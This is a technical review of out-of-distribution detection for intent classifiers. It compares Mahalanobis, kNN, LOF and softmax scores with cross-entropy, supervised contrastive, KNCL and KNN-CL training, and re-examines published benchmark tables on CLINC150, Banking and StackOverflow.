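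The within-class covariance S approaches zero. Let mⱼ be the mean of class j minus the average of all K class means. The vectors mⱼ approach the same length, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches −1/(K − 1), which is the widest equal spacing possible. For 77 intents this limit is −0.013, so the vectors are almost at right angles.

These clusters need not be Gaussian, even though their tightness and separation seem ideal for a distance score. The Mahalanobis score divides by the covariance, which magnifies the remaining deviations. Suppose collapse shrinks the second coordinate in the changed example from ±6 to ±0.006. The fitted variance then falls from 36 to 0.000036. The point (2, 0) still gets a squared distance of 0, and (2, 0.006) gets 1, just as (2, 6) did before the collapse.

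The Mahalanobis score can rank ordinary inputs as more unusual than outliers when the training variance shrinks much more in some directions than in others. If it shrank at the same rate in every direction, all distances would grow by the same factor and the ranking would not change. Suppose the training variance is 0.01 in one direction and 10⁻⁸ in another. For an ordinary test input, lying 0.001 from its class mean in the second direction adds 100 to the squared distance. For an outlier, lying 0.5 away in the first direction adds only 25.

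Tiny variances are also hard to estimate, and the score divides by them. If the true variance is 10⁻⁶ and the estimate is 10⁻⁸, that direction contributes 100 times as much to the score as it should. If the features collapse completely, S has no inverse. Sun and colleagues prefer kNN partly because the inverse may be unstable. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to S, as Talur and colleagues did for small samples, makes the calculation stable. But if the added number is much larger than the collapsed variances, the score becomes little more than Euclidean distance. *MahaVar* (2026) proposes a detector for collapsed features but still computes the distances with the ordinary shared covariance.

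Test features may not collapse as far as training features, which would make ordinary test inputs look too distant. Too little training data has the same effect, even when the features are Gaussian. Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, drew 5,000 points from a Gaussian in 2,000 dimensions, fitted a mean and covariance, and then drew new points from the same Gaussian. The new points lay much farther from the fitted model than the training points did. In theory, their squared distance should average about 1.67 times that of the training points. An outlier had to be more than 62 units away to stand out, but 50 units was enough with 20,000 training points.

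In a second simulation, with two Gaussian classes and 1,000 training points in each, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of about 50% in 2,000 dimensions, while the local outlier factor stayed above 80%. A shared covariance estimated from only 2,000 points has no true inverse in that many dimensions. With 10,000 points per class, the Mahalanobis score came close to the local outlier factor. Poor detection therefore does not prove that the Gaussian assumption is wrong, because too little training data can also cause it.

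Maciejewski and colleagues found a similar gap between training and test distances in a real network, a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10, when they fitted a separate covariance to each class. The network has 2,048 features, and CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. They attribute the gap to the number of images, which is plausible given the simulations. Collapse might also contribute, and their comparison cannot separate the two causes.

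### Are real features Gaussian?

In 2021 Morteza and Li described the Gaussian assumption as empirically validated. They cited Lee and colleagues and added a two-dimensional map of CIFAR-10 features made with UMAP, a method that mainly preserves which points are neighbours. Such a map can show that classes form separate groups, but it gives little information about their shape in the full feature space, which has far more dimensions.

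The evidence against Gaussian clusters is also thinner than its citations suggest. Zhang and colleagues write that learned features fail the Henze–Zirkler test, which checks whether multivariate data are Gaussian, and they cite Ghosal and colleagues for this. But the Ghosal paper is about nearest neighbours in high dimensions and does not cite Henze and Zirkler. Zhang and colleagues appear to have meant the 2022 paper by Sun and colleagues, which shares two authors with the Ghosal paper.

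Sun and colleagues report the test in a two-sentence footnote, where they write that the features of each class are not normally distributed at the 0.05 significance level. The footnote omits the network, layer, sample size and test statistic. The rest of the paper uses features from just before the classification layer, with 512 dimensions for CIFAR-10 and 2,048 for ImageNet. But some of its networks were trained with cross-entropy and others with supervised contrastive loss, so the footnote may not be about cross-entropy features.

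A rejection by a normality test is unsurprising, because the last features of a standard ResNet cannot be exactly Gaussian. They are averages of outputs that cannot be negative, while a Gaussian always gives some probability to negative values. With enough images, a good test will detect this difference. The size of the difference matters for out-of-distribution detection, but a rejection alone does not show it.

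Sample size alone can change the result of a normality test. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, and it is 0 for a Gaussian. A value of 0.1 is a mild departure. With 500 observations of one feature, it is about half a standard error from zero, so a test would normally miss it. With 50,000, it is more than four standard errors away, and the test rejects normality.

*Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026), a paper on networks that learn new classes over time, raises the same objection to Mardia's test, which uses skewness and kurtosis to check for multivariate normality. On large sets of deep features, the test can reject normality because of deviations too mild to affect the methods that use those features. The paper instead uses two-dimensional t-SNE maps with ellipses drawn for the fitted Gaussians. These maps seem a poor substitute because t-SNE, like UMAP, distorts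 distances and densities, so a cluster that is round on the map may not be round in feature space.

Plots of the feature values show more clearly how far they depart from a Gaussian, and the plots differ between networks. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) plots the last features of several ImageNet networks. For ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16, an image transformer, the ID features resemble the positive part of a Gaussian, which the paper takes as a sign that Gaussian assumptions may be realistic. But the plots compare ID data as a whole with outliers, whereas the Mahalanobis score assumes that each class is Gaussian in all dimensions at once. Sun and colleagues found that Mahalanobis did worse than kNN on all four outlier datasets when they used a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet with cross-entropy. On one dataset of scenes, Mahalanobis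 had an FPR95 of 80.51%, against 48.40% for kNN.

In *Mahalanobis++* (2025), Müller and Hein subtracted each class's mean from its training features and compared the resulting deviations with a Gaussian along three directions. For two image transformers, SwinV2-B and DeiT3, the deviations had much heavier tails, meaning that many more training images lay far from their class mean than a Gaussian predicts.

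Heavy tails in the ID features can hurt detection because they raise the threshold needed to accept most ID inputs. Suppose a network has 512 features, and 90% of ID inputs have a variance of 1 in every direction while the other 10% have a variance of 9. The fitted variance is 1.8, so the squared Mahalanobis distance is about 284 for the first group and 2,560 for the second. Accepting 95% of ID inputs means accepting half of the second group, which puts the threshold near 2,560. Outliers with a variance of 4 have an average squared distance of about 1,138, so the detector accepts them. If every ID input had a variance of 1, the threshold would be about 565, the same outliers would average 2,048, and the detector would reject nearly all of them.

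Müller and Hein did not find heavy tails in every network. In a third transformer, ViT-augreg, the lengths of the feature vectors varied roughly as a Gaussian model predicts, and they note that the Mahalanobis score detects outliers very well on that network. This fits the idea that the score works when its assumption roughly holds, though the networks also differ in other ways. All of these measurements come from image classifiers, so they do not establish whether the features of a fine-tuned intent classifier are close to Gaussian.

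## Does supervised contrastive training fit the scores any better?

The supervised contrastive loss (SupCon) acts directly on the similarity between features, so it seems better suited than cross-entropy to distance-based scores. It improves detection in most experiments. But it does not make each class's features Gaussian, and in an early experiment on intents it improved detection less with the Mahalanobis score than with two other scores.

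### The loss, term by term

Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020) introduced the loss in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*. They take a batch of labelled images and make two randomly altered copies of each. The network turns each copy i into a vector zᵢ of length 1, and the loss for that copy is

ℓᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) Σₚ log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ/τ) ]

P(i) is the set of positives, the other copies in the batch with the same label as i, and |P(i)| is their number. The index p runs over the positives, and a runs over every copy in the batch except i, including the negatives, which are the copies with other labels. All the vectors have length 1, so zᵢ·zₚ is the cosine of the angle between zᵢ and zₚ.

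The temperature τ controls how much the closest negatives dominate the loss. Suppose a query about a lost card has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with one negative and 0.1 with another, both from other intents. At a temperature of 0.5, the less similar negative counts for about 30% as much as the closer one in the denominator. At 0.1, a common setting for images, it counts for about 0.25% as much, so the loss mostly separates queries that the network is close to confusing.

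Khosla and colleagues also found that averaging over the positives inside the logarithm, rather than outside it, lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 78.7% to 67.4%.

### What the loss rewards

SupCon penalises some layouts that cross-entropy does not, such as the earlier example in which the second coordinate splits each class into two groups. SupCon treats the two groups as positives for each other, so a wide angle between them raises the loss.

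The numerator of the loss depends only on the total spread of each class. For a large class, the average cosine between two members is 1 − v, where v is the members' average squared distance from the class mean. So if v = 0.1, the numerator is the same whether the members form two tight groups or spread evenly over a hundred directions.

The denominator distinguishes these cases because it also contains the positives. Khosla and colleagues show that the pull towards a positive is proportional to 1/|P(i)| minus that positive's share of the denominator. If a query has two positives with cosines of 0.95 and 0.75, the temperature is 0.1 and the negatives are negligible, the shares are 0.88 and 0.12. The loss therefore pulls the query towards the farther positive and pushes it away from the nearer one. With v = 0.1 and no negatives, the loss is about 0.43 higher when a large class is split into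 two tight groups than when it is spread over many directions.

SupCon therefore discourages one kind of non-Gaussian class, but it has no term for the tails of a class's distribution or for whether classes have the same covariance. Vectors of length 1 also cannot be exactly Gaussian, since a Gaussian with spread in every direction produces vectors of varying length. A tight cluster on the sphere may still be close enough to Gaussian for a Gaussian score to work.

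### The projection head

The loss usually uses different vectors from the features that the detector scores. Khosla and colleagues place a small network, the projection head, between the encoder and the loss. The encoder produces 2,048 features, and the head reduces these to the 128 numbers in z. After training, they discard the head and train a linear classifier on the 2,048 features with cross-entropy.

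The loss therefore affects the scored features only through the head. If the head is a single linear layer from 2,048 to 128 dimensions, the features can change in at least 1,920 independent directions without changing its output. In the split-class example, a head that drops the second coordinate would remove the penalty for the split. The split would still affect the Mahalanobis score, which uses the features before the head.

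Sun and colleagues tested kNN on an ImageNet network trained with SupCon and found that the features before the head worked better than the head's output on all four outlier datasets. The loss is computed on the head's output, so a close match between loss and score does not seem to be all that matters. They suggest that the larger feature vector keeps more information. *Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning* (2024) also notes that features taken before the head work better in later tasks. The head's output may lose details that don't help to separate the known classes but would help to recognise an outlier.

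### The same minimum as cross-entropy

In theory, SupCon and cross-entropy can lead to the same features. Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* for a SupCon loss computed directly on the encoder's output. Both losses reach their minimum at complete neural collapse, where each of the K classes is at a single point and the points are evenly spaced on a sphere.

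The proof assumes that the encoder can place the training features anywhere, that every class has the same number of examples, and that the feature space has at least K − 1 dimensions. It also requires SupCon features to lie on a sphere. For cross-entropy, it limits the length of the features and either limits or penalises the size of the classifier's weights.

Those limits are needed because cross-entropy has no minimum without them. With two classes, if features have length at most ρ and class weights have length at most r, the lowest possible loss is log(1 + exp(−2ρr)). This is 0.127 when ρr = 1 and about 0.00005 when ρr = 5, and it keeps falling as the limits loosen.

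The Mahalanobis score isn't defined at the shared minimum, because the within-class covariance has no inverse there. When the conditions of the proof hold, any difference in detection between the two losses has to come from how training approaches the minimum, from the architecture, or from inputs outside the training set, which the theorem doesn't cover.

The theorem's conditions do not always hold. The ImageNet networks that Sun and colleagues trained with SupCon have 1,000 classes, but the head outputs only 128 dimensions, which have room for at most 129 evenly spaced classes. The minimum in the theorem therefore does not exist in the head's output space, where the loss is applied.

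On image benchmarks, Graf and colleagues found that SupCon networks tended to end closer to the shared minimum than cross-entropy networks and to generalise better. They conjecture that this is mainly because the two losses are optimised differently. In one test, they randomly labelled a growing share of CIFAR-10 images. Earlier work had found that the time cross-entropy needs to fit such labels grows roughly in proportion to their share. With SupCon, the time grew faster, and beyond some share the network could not fit the labels within the allotted training.

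### SupCon with the Mahalanobis score on intents

Zeng and colleagues applied SupCon to intent detection in 2021. They trained an LSTM (a recurrent network) or BERT on CLINC150 with SupCon for 100 epochs, then with cross-entropy for 10 epochs. The baseline was the same network trained with cross-entropy alone. They applied the SupCon loss directly to the intent features, without a projection head. As extra positives, they added slightly altered copies of each query's representation, chosen to be difficult for the classifier. The table gives the LSTM's OOD F1 on the full dataset.

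| Score | Cross-entropy | SupCon, then cross-entropy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 65.23 | 67.68 | 2.45 |
| Local outlier factor | 58.78 | 61.80 | 3.02 |
| MSP | 34.91 | 39.34 | 4.43 |

Changing the score made more difference than changing the loss. Replacing the local outlier factor with the Mahalanobis score on the cross-entropy network added 6.45 points of F1, over twice as much as SupCon added to either score. The Mahalanobis score gained the least from SupCon, and the order of the gains was the same on CLINC-Small. If SupCon helped mainly by making the classes more Gaussian, the Mahalanobis score should have gained the most. The comparison is rough because F1 may be easier to raise from a low starting level, and part of each gain comes from the altered copies.

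SupCon made the classes tighter, reducing the average within-class variance of the LSTM's features on test queries by about 24%. But the classes still differed greatly in tightness. The loosest class had about 2,300 times the variance of the tightest under cross-entropy, and about 4,300 times after SupCon. These ratios compare the extremes of 150 classes with only 30 test queries each, so they exaggerate the typical difference, but they provide no evidence that SupCon brought the features closer to the shared covariance that the Mahalanobis score assumes.

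The order of training also mattered. When Zeng and colleagues trained with cross-entropy first and SupCon last, OOD F1 with the Mahalanobis score was 63.40, below cross-entropy alone. Optimising both losses together gave 67.25. They attribute the drop to SupCon disturbing the mapping from features to labels. An outdated classification layer alone can't explain it, because the Mahalanobis score doesn't use that layer. The features themselves must have become less suitable for the score, even though SupCon had shaped them last.

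SupCon helped more when training data were scarce. With 10% of the training queries, or about ten per intent, it raised OOD F1 from 42.16 to 50.10. The gain was 3.37 points with half the queries and 2.45 with all. This fits the view that the two losses give different results because data are limited, since an ideal encoder would reach the same layout with either loss.

### The same pair on images

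In *SSD*, Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021) combined SupCon with a Mahalanobis score for images and called the combination SSD+. They used the version of the loss with the average inside the logarithm, which Khosla and colleagues had found less accurate for classification.

Their score also differs from the usual Mahalanobis score in that it fits a single Gaussian to all the training features, because this worked better than fitting one to each class. It therefore doesn't measure how close an input is to any particular class. Suppose ten classes have collapsed to evenly spaced points on a sphere of radius 1. The points span nine directions, with a variance of 1/9 in each, so every class mean has a squared distance of 9. Any other vector of length 1 within those nine directions also has a squared distance of 9, including one that points halfway between two classes. An outlier gets a larger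 distance only if its features extend into other directions, where the training features hardly vary.

These results are AUROCs for a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the outliers. They separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the score.

| Score | Cross-entropy | SupCon |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 55.3% | 71.0% |
| Softmax probabilities | 78.0% | 78.3% |

SupCon greatly improved the Mahalanobis score, which had been not much better than chance. (The paper's main text gives 72.1% instead of 71.0%.) But softmax probabilities from the cross-entropy network worked better still. When Sehwag and colleagues compare SSD+ with rival methods, they report the 78.3% result, which comes from the softmax probabilities of a small classifier trained on the SupCon features. So on this pair of datasets, SupCon added only 0.3 points to the best score available without it.

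Other outliers gave different results. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, SupCon raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score from 90.6% to 93.4%. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and texture photographs as the outliers, SupCon lowered the AUROC from 98.8% to 81.2% and raised FPR95 from 2.3% to 68.1%. The comparison slightly favours cross-entropy, because the paper reports the cross-entropy network's best result from several ways of grouping the training features.

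### SupCon with nearest neighbours

Sun and colleagues tested each loss with both the Mahalanobis and kNN scores, and called the pairing of SupCon and kNN "KNN+". Of the results on images, theirs most clearly separate the effect of the loss from that of the score. The table shows the average FPR95.

| Score | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, SupCon | ImageNet, cross-entropy | ImageNet, SupCon |
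|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 37.94% | 16.52% | 87.43% | 63.24% |
| kNN | 29.15% | 11.07% | 54.68% | 38.47% |

On CIFAR-10, the loss mattered more than the score. Changing from cross-entropy to SupCon cut FPR95 by 21.4 points with Mahalanobis and 18.1 with kNN, while changing from Mahalanobis to kNN cut it by 8.8 points on the cross-entropy network and 5.5 on the SupCon network. On ImageNet, the score mattered more. Changing to kNN cut FPR95 by 32.8 points on the cross-entropy network and 24.8 on the SupCon network, while changing to SupCon cut it by 24.2 points with Mahalanobis and 16.2 with kNN.

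SupCon helped Mahalanobis more than it helped kNN on both datasets, which narrowed the gap between the two scores but did not close it. This could be because SupCon features suit a Gaussian score better, or because Mahalanobis had more room to improve.

Two problems make it hard to attribute these differences to the loss alone. On CIFAR-10, the SupCon networks trained for 500 epochs and the cross-entropy network for 100, so some of the improvement may come from longer training. The Mahalanobis results for SupCon are for SSD+, which Sun and colleagues describe as fitting one Gaussian per class. If they used the original method, with one Gaussian for all classes, the score in that row changed along with the loss. The kNN row doesn't have this second problem.

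Contrary to the averages, SupCon made Mahalanobis worse on iSUN, a set of scene photographs, where its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 rose from 6.02% with cross-entropy to 33.60% with SupCon. With kNN, SupCon lowered FPR95 on all five outlier datasets. Outliers close to the training classes remained difficult for both scores. With CIFAR-100 as the outliers, KNN+ accepted 38.83% of them and SSD+ 45.50%.

### When the score uses class labels

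In *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022) avoided unequal training times by training every network for 300 epochs. All the networks had the same encoder and 128 output features. Besides cross-entropy and SupCon, they used MoCo, a contrastive method that needs no class labels. It treats two altered copies of the same image as positives and other images as negatives.

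They scored each network in two ways. Kernel density estimation (KDE) estimates the density at a test input from its distances to the training features and ignores class labels. Their Mahalanobis score uses the labels to fit a separate covariance to each class. The table shows each score's mean AUROC over 16 pairs of training and outlier datasets, including CIFAR, SVHN and sets of small greyscale images.

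| Training | KDE | Mahalanobis | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 87.7% | 89.1% | +1.4 |
| SupCon | 86.7% | 90.8% | +4.1 |
| MoCo | 54.4% | 86.2% | +31.8 |

SupCon was slightly worse than cross-entropy with KDE and slightly better with Mahalanobis. This is the best evidence among these experiments that a loss can suit one score and not another. Much of SupCon's gain from Mahalanobis comes from the two pairs where the network was trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Without those pairs, Mahalanobis still adds 1.9 points for SupCon and nothing for cross-entropy.

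Keshtmand and colleagues attribute the pattern to the number of directions in which the features vary strongly. Contrastive training generally produced more such directions than cross-entropy, though SupCon did not on CIFAR-100. With KDE, variation unrelated to class can bring outliers close to training features. Class labels help separate this variation from the differences between classes. The explanation is plausible, but the two scores also differ in whether they rescale distances and whether they assume a Gaussian, so the labels may not explain the whole change.

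Training with labels helped when the outliers resembled the training data. Both SupCon, which uses labels, and MoCo, which doesn't, were tested with the Mahalanobis score on networks trained on CIFAR-10. When the outliers came from CIFAR-100, SupCon reached an AUROC of 90.2% and MoCo 78.4%. When the outliers were handwritten digits, which look much less like CIFAR-10, MoCo did better, with 98.8% against 95.1% for SupCon.

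The same study fitted one Gaussian to each class and one to the whole training set, then measured how much each class's Gaussian differed from the overall one. Classifiers tended to assign outliers to the classes that differed least. For the bank, this might be an intent that covers many kinds of general question. A class-specific Mahalanobis score could make the same mistake. Suppose that intent has a variance of 9 in some direction and a narrower intent has a variance of 1. An outlier 6 units from both means in that direction gets a squared distance of 4 from the broad intent and 36 from the narrow one, so it is more likely to be accepted as an example of the broad intent.

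## Does matching the objective to the score improve detection?

The losses discussed so far come from work on classification, and researchers chose the detection scores separately. In 2022 Mou and colleagues designed the two together in a system called UniNL. Their neighbour-based loss and score together detected outliers better than the other eleven combinations they tried. This result alone doesn't show that the matching was responsible, because it would also appear if the loss and the score were each better than the alternatives.

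### A loss restricted to nearest neighbours

SupCon pulls a query towards every other query of its intent in the batch. Mou and colleagues argue that detection depends more on what lies close to a query, so their loss, KNCL (K-nearest neighbour contrastive learning), ignores everything else. For each query i, let N(i) be its k nearest neighbours in the batch, with k = 5. Neighbours with the same intent are positives and the rest are negatives. The loss is

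ℓᵢ = −(1/k) Σⱼ log [ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ/τ) ]

where j runs over the positives in N(i) and a runs over all of N(i). Training follows the schedule that Zeng and colleagues used for SupCon, with altered copies of the queries and a short final stage of cross-entropy.

The score is the average distance from a test query to its five nearest training queries, after scaling all features to length 1. Sun and colleagues' version used only the distance to the k-th neighbour.

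This loss only partly matches this score. If all five neighbours have the right intent and are equally similar to the query, the loss is log 5, or about 1.61, whether that similarity is 0.9 or 0.5. Once a query's neighbours all share its intent, KNCL does not pull them closer, although the score measures exactly that distance. When the neighbourhood is mixed, the loss does pull positives closer relative to negatives. If no neighbour has the right intent, the sum is empty and the query gets no correction, unless an altered copy of it supplies a positive.

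### KNN-CL

Zhou, Liu and Qiu (2022) developed a similar loss at the same time in *KNN-Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Domain Intent Classification* and gave a clearer reason for it. Some out-of-domain queries lie between intents, while others are surrounded by queries from a single intent. If an intent's queries form two groups with an out-of-domain query between them, a loss that pulls the groups together closes the gap and makes the out-of-domain query look more familiar.

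For each query, Zhou and colleagues' loss, KNN-CL, treats the k nearest queries of the same intent as positives, even if queries of other intents are closer, and all queries of other intents as negatives. More distant queries of the same intent do not appear in the formula, so the loss neither pulls them closer nor pushes them away. Zhou and colleagues claim that it pushes them away because they multiply and divide by a sum over the whole intent and then interpret the two resulting terms separately, but the sum cancels.

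Finding near neighbours of the same intent requires many examples. In a batch of 100 queries from CLINC150, each query shares its intent with about 0.65 others on average. KNN-CL therefore keeps a queue of 6,500 to 8,000 recent feature vectors, or roughly 50 per intent, while UniNL doesn't use a queue. KNN-CL also uses a cross-entropy loss during the same training and detects outliers with the local outlier factor (LOF).

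With BERT on CLINC150, KNN-CL and LOF reached an OOD F1 of 76.36, compared with 70.05 for SupCon and LOF. Restricting the positives to near neighbours may explain little of this gain. In the paper's plots, F1 on CLINC150 varies by at most about a point as k goes from about 20 to 80, and the queue usually holds fewer than 80 examples of an intent, so k = 80 usually excludes none of them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the queue helps by supplying more negatives. They did not combine KNN-CL with MSP or the Mahalanobis score, so their results can't show whether it suits LOF better than those scores.

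They tested whether SupCon features of intents are Gaussian, which the image studies could not settle. They report in the introduction that 57% of CLINC150 intents passed, but according to the appendix, this figure is an average share of feature dimensions. For each intent, they took 50 queries, tested 256 feature dimensions one at a time, kept the 128 with the highest p-values, and calculated the share of those that the test did not reject. This share averaged 57% on CLINC150, 36% on CLINC-Small and 21% on StackOverflow. If the features were Gaussian, almost all the kept dimensions would have passed, especially since the half with the lowest p-values had been dropped.

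These departures did not predict how well the Mahalanobis score performed. On StackOverflow, where the features looked least Gaussian, it reached 88.99 against 84.45 for LOF on SupCon features with a quarter of the classes known, but only 68.83 against 71.71 with three quarters known.

### Twelve combinations on CLINC150

Mou and colleagues combined three losses with four scores, using an LSTM as the encoder. The table gives OOD F1 on the full dataset.

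| Score | Cross-entropy | SupCon | KNCL | Gain from cross-entropy to KNCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 54.90 | 59.64 | 66.98 | 12.08 |
| LOF | 58.78 | 61.80 | 66.30 | 7.52 |
| Mahalanobis | 65.23 | 67.68 | 70.37 | 5.14 |
| kNN | 72.32 | 74.17 | 76.53 | 4.21 |

KNCL is the best loss for every score, and kNN is the best score for every loss. Changing the loss from cross-entropy to KNCL adds an average of 7.2 points across the four scores. Changing the score from MSP to kNN adds an average of 13.8 points across the three losses. These averages are the main effects of the loss and the score.

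The matching claim also requires a statistical interaction, meaning that KNCL should help the kNN score more than the others, because only kNN is supposed to exploit what the model learns from KNCL. In the table, kNN gains the least. The order is the same when SupCon is the starting point, where KNCL adds 7.34 points with MSP, 4.50 with LOF, 2.69 with Mahalanobis and 2.36 with kNN.

Matching the loss to the score gives no bonus beyond the sum of the improvements from changing each separately. Cross-entropy with Mahalanobis gives 65.23. Changing only the score to kNN adds 7.09 points, and changing only the loss to KNCL adds 5.14, for a sum of 77.46. The matched pair, KNCL with kNN, reaches 76.53. Starting from LOF or MSP instead of Mahalanobis, the matched pair falls short of the sum by 3.31 or 7.87 points, respectively.

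Cross-entropy with kNN (72.32) also beats KNCL with Mahalanobis (70.37), so changing only the detection score works better than changing only the training objective.

LOF is also a problem for the claim, because it has the lowest F1 in the KNCL column, slightly below MSP. LOF too compares a query with its neighbours, so KNCL should have removed the mismatch that Mou and colleagues saw in earlier work that used it.

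A score that starts at 72 has less room to improve than one that starts at 55, which may explain why kNN gains the least from KNCL in absolute terms. Measured as a share of the distance to 100, KNCL's gain is 27% for MSP, 18% for LOF, and 15% for both Mahalanobis and kNN. Even on this scale, kNN gains no more than Mahalanobis, a Gaussian score that KNCL was not designed for.

### The smaller dataset

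CLINC-Small is kinder to the claim.

| Score | Cross-entropy | SupCon | KNCL | Gain from cross-entropy to KNCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.04 | 47.33 | 59.55 | 7.51 |
| LOF | 53.90 | 57.48 | 62.63 | 8.73 |
| Mahalanobis | 61.07 | 63.83 | 66.18 | 5.11 |
| kNN | 66.65 | 70.42 | 72.79 | 6.14 |

LOF now gains the most, and kNN gains more than Mahalanobis. As a share of the distance to 100, the two neighbour-based scores gain the most, with 19% for LOF and 18% for kNN, compared with 16% for MSP and 13% for Mahalanobis. This is the best support for matching in either table, but it is weak because the differences are small and the pattern doesn't appear in the full dataset. Cross-entropy with kNN again beats KNCL with Mahalanobis, though only by 66.65 to 66.18.

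SupCon lowers MSP's F1 from 52.04 to 47.33, the only case in either table where a contrastive loss does worse than cross-entropy. Recall fell from 45.16% to 34.64%, while the precision implied by F1 and recall rose from about 61% to 75%. The detector flagged roughly 460 queries instead of 740. A threshold that flags fewer queries could produce this result even if SupCon had not made the ranking any worse, which is a simpler explanation than a mismatch between SupCon and softmax probabilities.

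The matched pair is the best combination on both datasets, but most of its advantage is the sum of separate gains from a better loss and a better score.

### How far to trust the grid

Each cell is an average over five runs, with no measure of spread. Mou and colleagues report a t-test with p < 0.01 but don't specify which cells it compares. Talur and colleagues report spreads over 20 runs of a few-shot RoBERTa classifier. Their AUROC varied by less than half a point on CLINC150, but by 3 to 9 points on SNIPS with five examples per intent. Interactions of about one point, like some of those above, are hard to interpret without a measure of spread.

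Four cells on the full dataset also seem to come from older experiments. The cross-entropy and SupCon results for LOF and Mahalanobis match, to the second decimal, those that Zeng and colleagues published a year earlier. If Mou and colleagues reused them, KNCL's gains with these two scores are measured against older runs. The MSP and kNN rows do not have this problem, and they still show a much larger gain from KNCL with MSP than with kNN.

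With KNCL, Mahalanobis and kNN catch almost the same share of outliers (71.59% and 72.08%), but their F1 scores differ because Mahalanobis wrongly rejects about 320 of the 4,500 supported queries and kNN about 160. Reporting AUROC for each combination of training objective and detection score, as well as F1 at a single threshold, would show how much of this difference comes from the ranking and how much from the threshold.

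In the appendix, Mou and colleagues vary the order of training and keep the kNN score fixed. The result is the hardest one to reconcile with the claim that matching the objective to the score improves detection.

| Training | OOD recall | OOD F1 |
|---|---|---|
| KNCL only | 62.41 | 60.31 |
| Cross-entropy only | 67.03 | 73.32 |
| Cross-entropy, then KNCL | 71.55 | 72.57 |
| Both at once | 69.25 | 73.16 |
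| KNCL, then cross-entropy | 72.08 | 76.53 |

(The main results give 72.32 for cross-entropy only, with the same recall and ID accuracy, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint. If 73.32 is right, KNCL's gain with kNN shrinks to 3.21.)

Training with KNCL alone matches the objective to the score most closely, yet it does worst by more than 12 points. Some of that gap may come from the threshold, because the paper sets it by ID classification and a network trained only with KNCL has no working classifier. But finishing with KNCL instead of cross-entropy is also about 4 points worse. KNCL seems to work mainly as preparation for cross-entropy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it helps by producing the features that kNN needs.

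Mou and colleagues explain why matching the objective to the score helps by showing that outliers are less similar to their nearest training queries after training with KNCL than with other losses. But detection also depends on how similar ID test queries are to their nearest training queries. If that similarity fell too, the ranking might not improve.

### Results with BERT

In their BERT experiments, Mou and colleagues compare UniNL with other complete methods, so these results can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the score. The table gives OOD F1, with the percentage of known classes after each dataset's name.

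| Dataset | KNN-CL | UniNL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 76.36 | 78.92 | 2.56 |
| Banking, 25% | 90.19 | 92.46 | 2.27 |
| Banking, 75% | 67.66 | 69.44 | 1.78 |
| StackOverflow, 25% | 92.70 | 96.33 | 3.63 |
| StackOverflow, 75% | 74.20 | 74.54 | 0.34 |

UniNL scores highest in every setting, but its lead is only 0.34 on StackOverflow with 75% of classes known. The KNN-CL figures come from Zhou and colleagues' paper, and their randomly chosen hidden classes may have been different. That choice affects the scores considerably. When Zhou and colleagues repeated their runs on one fixed set of known classes, KNN-CL reached 93.19 on Banking with 25% known and 76.95 on StackOverflow with 75% known, both higher than UniNL's results.

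Baselines vary even more between papers. For SupCon on Banking with 25% known, Mou and colleagues report 75.82 and Zhou and colleagues report 89.44, nominally with the same Mahalanobis score. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* reports an F1 of 15.26 for KNN-CL on StackOverflow with 25% known, while the original paper reports 92.70. In the same 2026 comparison, KNN-CL is the best of the earlier methods on CLINC150 with 25% known, so its low score on StackOverflow probably comes from the threshold or the implementation. Because results for the same method can vary this much, a difference of two or three points between published methods is weak evidence that one is better.

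### Other tests on intents

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection through Soft Clustering with Non-Negative Kernel Regression*, Gulati, Dong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT for comparing sentences, as an intent classifier. They applied many scores to the same features and averaged the AUROCs over five runs.

| Score | Banking, 50% known | CLINC150 | 20 Newsgroups, 50% known |
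|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.26% | 96.43% | 79.52% |
| Mahalanobis | 92.63% | 97.81% | 73.16% |
| kNN | 92.34% | 97.89% | 81.40% |

On both intent datasets, kNN and Mahalanobis perform almost equally well, although the training was ordinary classification, which matches neither score. The 7-point lead of kNN over Mahalanobis on Mou and colleagues' cross-entropy network therefore does not hold for intent datasets in general, though F1 and AUROC are not directly comparable. On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of forum posts, Mahalanobis does much worse than kNN and worse even than MSP. The choice of score can therefore still matter a lot on text, and we could not have predicted from the intent results where it would.

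*Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection* (2022) tests two more pairings on BERT, with ten runs each. The first is the combination that Mou and colleagues had criticised, LOF on features trained with a loss that widens the margins between classes. The supposed mismatch made little difference to overall accuracy. On Banking, accuracy was 72.14% with the margin loss and 71.69% for the plain LOF baseline. On CLINC150, it was 85.58% with the margin loss and 86.02% for the baseline.

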